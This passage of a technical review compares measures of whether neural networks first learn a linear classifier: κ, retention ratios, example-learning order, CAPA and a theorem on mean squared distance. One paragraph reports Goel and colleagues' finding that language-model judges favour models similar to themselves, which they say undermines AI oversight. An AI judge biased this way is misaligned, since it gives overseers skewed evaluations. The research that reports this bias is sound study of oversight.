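Mangalam and Prabhu's simple models, however, were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and support vector machines with a radial kernel, which compare an image with stored training images. Neither is linear in the pixels, so their result adds to the doubt about whether early learning favours linear functions specifically. Nobody seems to have compared a linear and a non-linear reference of equal accuracy on the same run.

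Mangalam and Prabhu also found examples that the simple model classified correctly and the fully trained network did not. They write in their abstract that these occurred in all the datasets, but in their conference slides they make an exception for MNIST. They call the examples intriguing, but some are to be expected. If a network with 95% accuracy made errors unrelated to those of a simple model with 75% accuracy, 3.75% of all examples would be of this kind. A final ratio above 1 means that there were fewer than chance would produce. These examples still matter for the second claim, since a network that fails on them has not kept everything the simple model could do.

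R₊ and κ are both useful for testing retention, while μ is a weak test of it. The next table covers the earlier networks with 95% accuracy whose μ values were hard to tell apart late in training.

| Where the network's errors fall | Fraction of the maximum μ | κ | R₊ | R₋ | R₊/R₋ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on photographs L gets right | 0.52 | −0.09 | 93% | 100% | 0.93 |
| Unrelated to L's errors | 0.80 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 1 |
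| All on photographs L gets wrong | 0.91 | 0.27 | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |

κ and the ratio have a fixed value for unrelated errors, so a reader can tell at once which side of chance a network is on. The drawback of κ is that its largest possible value depends on the accuracies. Here it is 0.27, and someone used to values between 0 and 1 might take that for a weak relation when it is the strongest one possible.

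### The order in which networks learn examples

Another way to study early learning is to train many networks and ask whether they learn the same examples first. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, define the true-positive agreement of an example x after a given number of epochs as

TPa(x) = (number of networks that classify x correctly) / (number of networks).

A complementary score, called agreement, is the largest fraction of networks that give x the same label, right or wrong. Averaging TPa(x) over training gives an accessibility score, which is higher for examples that the networks learn sooner.

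They trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each from different random weights. Almost from the start, most examples had TPa values near 0 or near 1, meaning that at any given epoch nearly all the networks had learned the example or nearly none had. If the networks had learned independently, the values would have clustered around the average accuracy. As training went on, examples moved from the group near 0 to the group near 1.

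Different architectures also learned examples in a similar order. Accessibility scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, which is much less accurate. ResNet-50 first learned the examples that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the first claim. They removed the non-linear steps from a convolutional network, so that each output was a linear function of the pixels. They trained 100 of these linear networks and 100 ordinary ones to distinguish five kinds of small mammal. The linear networks averaged 43% accuracy and the ordinary ones 56%. Early in training, when the two types were equally accurate, they got roughly the same images right. The ordinary networks later learned to classify images that the linear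 ones kept getting wrong. This matches the pattern that Nakkiran and colleagues describe, here with five classes and a different measure, though the test set had only 500 images.

An experiment with AdaBoost by Hacohen and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. AdaBoost trains weak classifiers one after another, giving more weight to the examples that the earlier ones together got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. They ran it on CIFAR-10 with up to 100 linear classifiers and scored the images by how soon AdaBoost learned them. These scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' accessibility scores. Replacing the pixels with features from a network trained on ImageNet raised AdaBoost's accuracy sharply but lowered the correlation to 0.05.

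Networks could learn a linear classifier first and still not learn in the same order as AdaBoost built from linear classifiers, partly because AdaBoost's combined vote is not linear. Each member casts a yes-or-no vote, and a sum of such votes can separate classes that no single weighted sum of pixels can. Later members also give more weight to the images that earlier ones misclassified, whereas the claim that networks learn a linear classifier first concerns one classifier trained on the whole task.

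More fundamentally, the claim does not determine the order in which networks learn examples. A network could start as a copy of L with 40% of the labels flipped at random, then gradually lose this noise. Its explained share would be 1 throughout, but it would learn the examples in a random order. Hacohen and colleagues found something similar when they trained fully connected networks on two overlapping clouds of points that differed only in their averages, a problem for which the best possible classifier is linear. The networks showed no common order.

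The AdaBoost result does count against the looser claim that networks start with whatever examples are easy for linear methods in general, because a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the order in which they learn examples unexplained. One could test the stricter claim by correlating each image's accessibility with its distance from L's threshold, using the same L used to measure μ.

Researchers disagree about what produces the common order. Hacohen and colleagues found no common order when networks memorized random labels, and they link a shared order to successful generalization. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, used a stricter measure, the number of images that all the networks classify correctly divided by the number that at least one classifies correctly. With five DenseNets on CIFAR-10, they found agreement even under random labels, although it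 grew more slowly than with real labels. They conclude that the order comes from properties of the images, such as their number of edges and distinct regions.

Pliushch and colleagues compare their measure mainly with a lower bound, which is 1 minus the sum of the networks' error rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 1. This bound is easy to exceed. For five networks with 80% accuracy it is 0%, but unrelated errors would already give 33%. They add that the observed trends also exceed the chance level. If they are right about random labels, a shared order can arise without any relation between images and labels, so it isn't enough to show that networks are learning the linear part of the task.

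Pliushch and colleagues also object to κ because it can be very low when one outcome is much more common than the other. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy that agree on 93% of examples have a κ of only 0.26, because unrelated errors would already give 90.5% agreement. This low value seems right to me for testing whether a network resembles L, but the objection is a good reason to report the raw agreement as well.

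### Comparing outputs instead of labels

All the measures so far use only predicted labels. A network's output also reflects its confidence, which two other measures take into account.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, for comparing language models on multiple-choice questions. Suppose that each question has k options and that two models give option i the probabilities p₁(i) and p₂(i). The observed agreement is the average over questions of

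p₁(1)p₂(1) + p₁(2)p₂(2) + … + p₁(k)p₂(k),

which is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(k − 1),

where q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA then combines the two in the same way as κ, by dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess. Unlike κ, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. If there are two options and each model puts all its probability on one of them, CAPA is equal to κ.

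Goel and colleagues applied a measure of agreement to 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more if the two had been less alike before training.

CAPA is a poor choice for early training checkpoints because an early network's outputs are all close to 0.5, which keeps CAPA near zero no matter how closely the network follows L. Even two identical networks can have a CAPA of zero. If both give the correct class a probability of 0.75 on every example, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625.

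The mean squared distance avoids this problem. For a network with output f(x) and a linear model with output g(x), it is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over examples, and it is zero if the outputs are identical. Hu and colleagues use it in a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. Let d be the number of inputs, m the number of hidden units, n the number of training examples and η the step size. The simplest case is a network that trains only its first layer of weights, alongside a linear model that starts from zero and trains on the same examples with the same step size. With high probability, the average squared distance on the training examples is then at most

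C · d^(−kα)

at every step up to

T = c · d log d / η,

where C, c and k are positive constants. The number α can have any fixed value between 0 and 1/4, but n and m must both be at least of order d^(1+α), and η must be much smaller than d. A similar bound holds on new data from the same source. The distance thus shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

The other assumptions are:

- The inputs have an average of zero and are mixtures of independent variables without extreme values, and no single direction accounts for a large part of their variation.
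- The labels lie between −1 and 1 but can otherwise be anything.
- Training uses the squared error and all the examples at every step.
- The network starts with an output of exactly zero, which Hu and colleagues arrange by pairing hidden units that cancel each other out.

They prove similar results for training the second layer or both layers. These results can require a wider network, with m of order d^(2+α), and the extra input computed from the length of x.

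The proof concerns how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. This change depends on the neural tangent kernel, a complicated function of the two inputs. But two random inputs with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, and for such pairs the simplest terms in a series expansion of the kernel dominate. These are the terms a linear model has. Hu and colleagues show that the remaining terms are too small to matter at the start of training, and that the weights don't move far enough by step T to change this.

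If the inputs vary enough in every direction, d log d / η steps are enough for the linear model to come close to its best solution. The network therefore follows the linear model until that model has almost nothing left to learn, which is also when the linear phase ends according to the first claim. In a test on artificial data with 50 inputs, the losses of a network and its linear model were indistinguishable for about 1,000 steps. The distance between their outputs fell as the number of inputs rose.

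Close outputs are a stronger condition than a high μ, unless the outputs are tiny. If the mean squared distance is 0.0025, the outputs can differ by 0.2 or more on at most 6.25% of examples. On the rest, the labels can differ only if the linear model's output is within 0.2 of the threshold. If few examples are that close, the two models must agree on nearly all labels, and μ will be high if the linear model is reasonably accurate. A high μ does not imply close outputs. The reversed copy of L has an explained share of 1, but its outputs are on the opposite side of the threshold from L's for every example. Even a network that gives the same labels as the linear model can be far from it in mean squared distance, for example if its outputs are ten times as large.

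The qualification about tiny outputs matters at the start of training. The network and the linear model both start with outputs of zero, so the distance between them is small in the first steps even if the labels they predict have nothing in common. In the extreme case of parity labels, the theorem still applies because it allows any labels, but neither model learns anything in this period, so there is no performance to explain and μ is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore also divide the distance by the linear model's average squared output in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

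They present the theorem as an explanation of the 2019 finding. It is the best available explanation of the linear phase, but it doesn't fully cover the original experiments, which used deeper convolutional networks, the logistic loss and small batches. Photographs also probably violate the condition on the inputs, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a few directions account for most of the variation. The agreement they observed on photographs of cats and horses suggests that the result extends beyond its assumptions, though the theorem doesn't establish how far.

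### Which measures to report

The choice depends on the question.

| Question | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- |
| How much of the network's success does L account for? | μ and I(F;Y), with the null share |
| How often do they give the same label? | Raw agreement |
| Do they share more mistakes than their accuracies predict? | κ |
| Does the network still get right what L gets right? | R₊, with R₋ for comparison |
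| Do two models choose the same wrong answers when there are many classes? | CAPA |
| Do separately trained networks learn the same examples first? | True-positive agreement and accessibility |
| Does the network's output follow the linear model's, and not only its label? | Mean squared distance, relative to the size of the outputs |

For a two-class task, there is little reason to choose only one of the measures that compare labels. The eight counts for the combinations of F, L and Y at a checkpoint are enough to compute μ, I(F;Y), raw agreement, κ, R₊ and R₋, as well as the null share and bootstrap intervals for that checkpoint. Publishing the counts would also let readers find errors. If the counts for T0 had been published, any reader could have settled the mismatch between the 2019 paper's main text and its appendix.

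Researchers need the predicted label for every test example, not only the counts, to follow individual examples from one checkpoint to the next or to compare several choices of L on the same photographs. Goel and colleagues ask researchers to release such predictions alongside benchmark scores. For a test set of 10,000 photographs and two classes, the labels at one checkpoint take up 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes.
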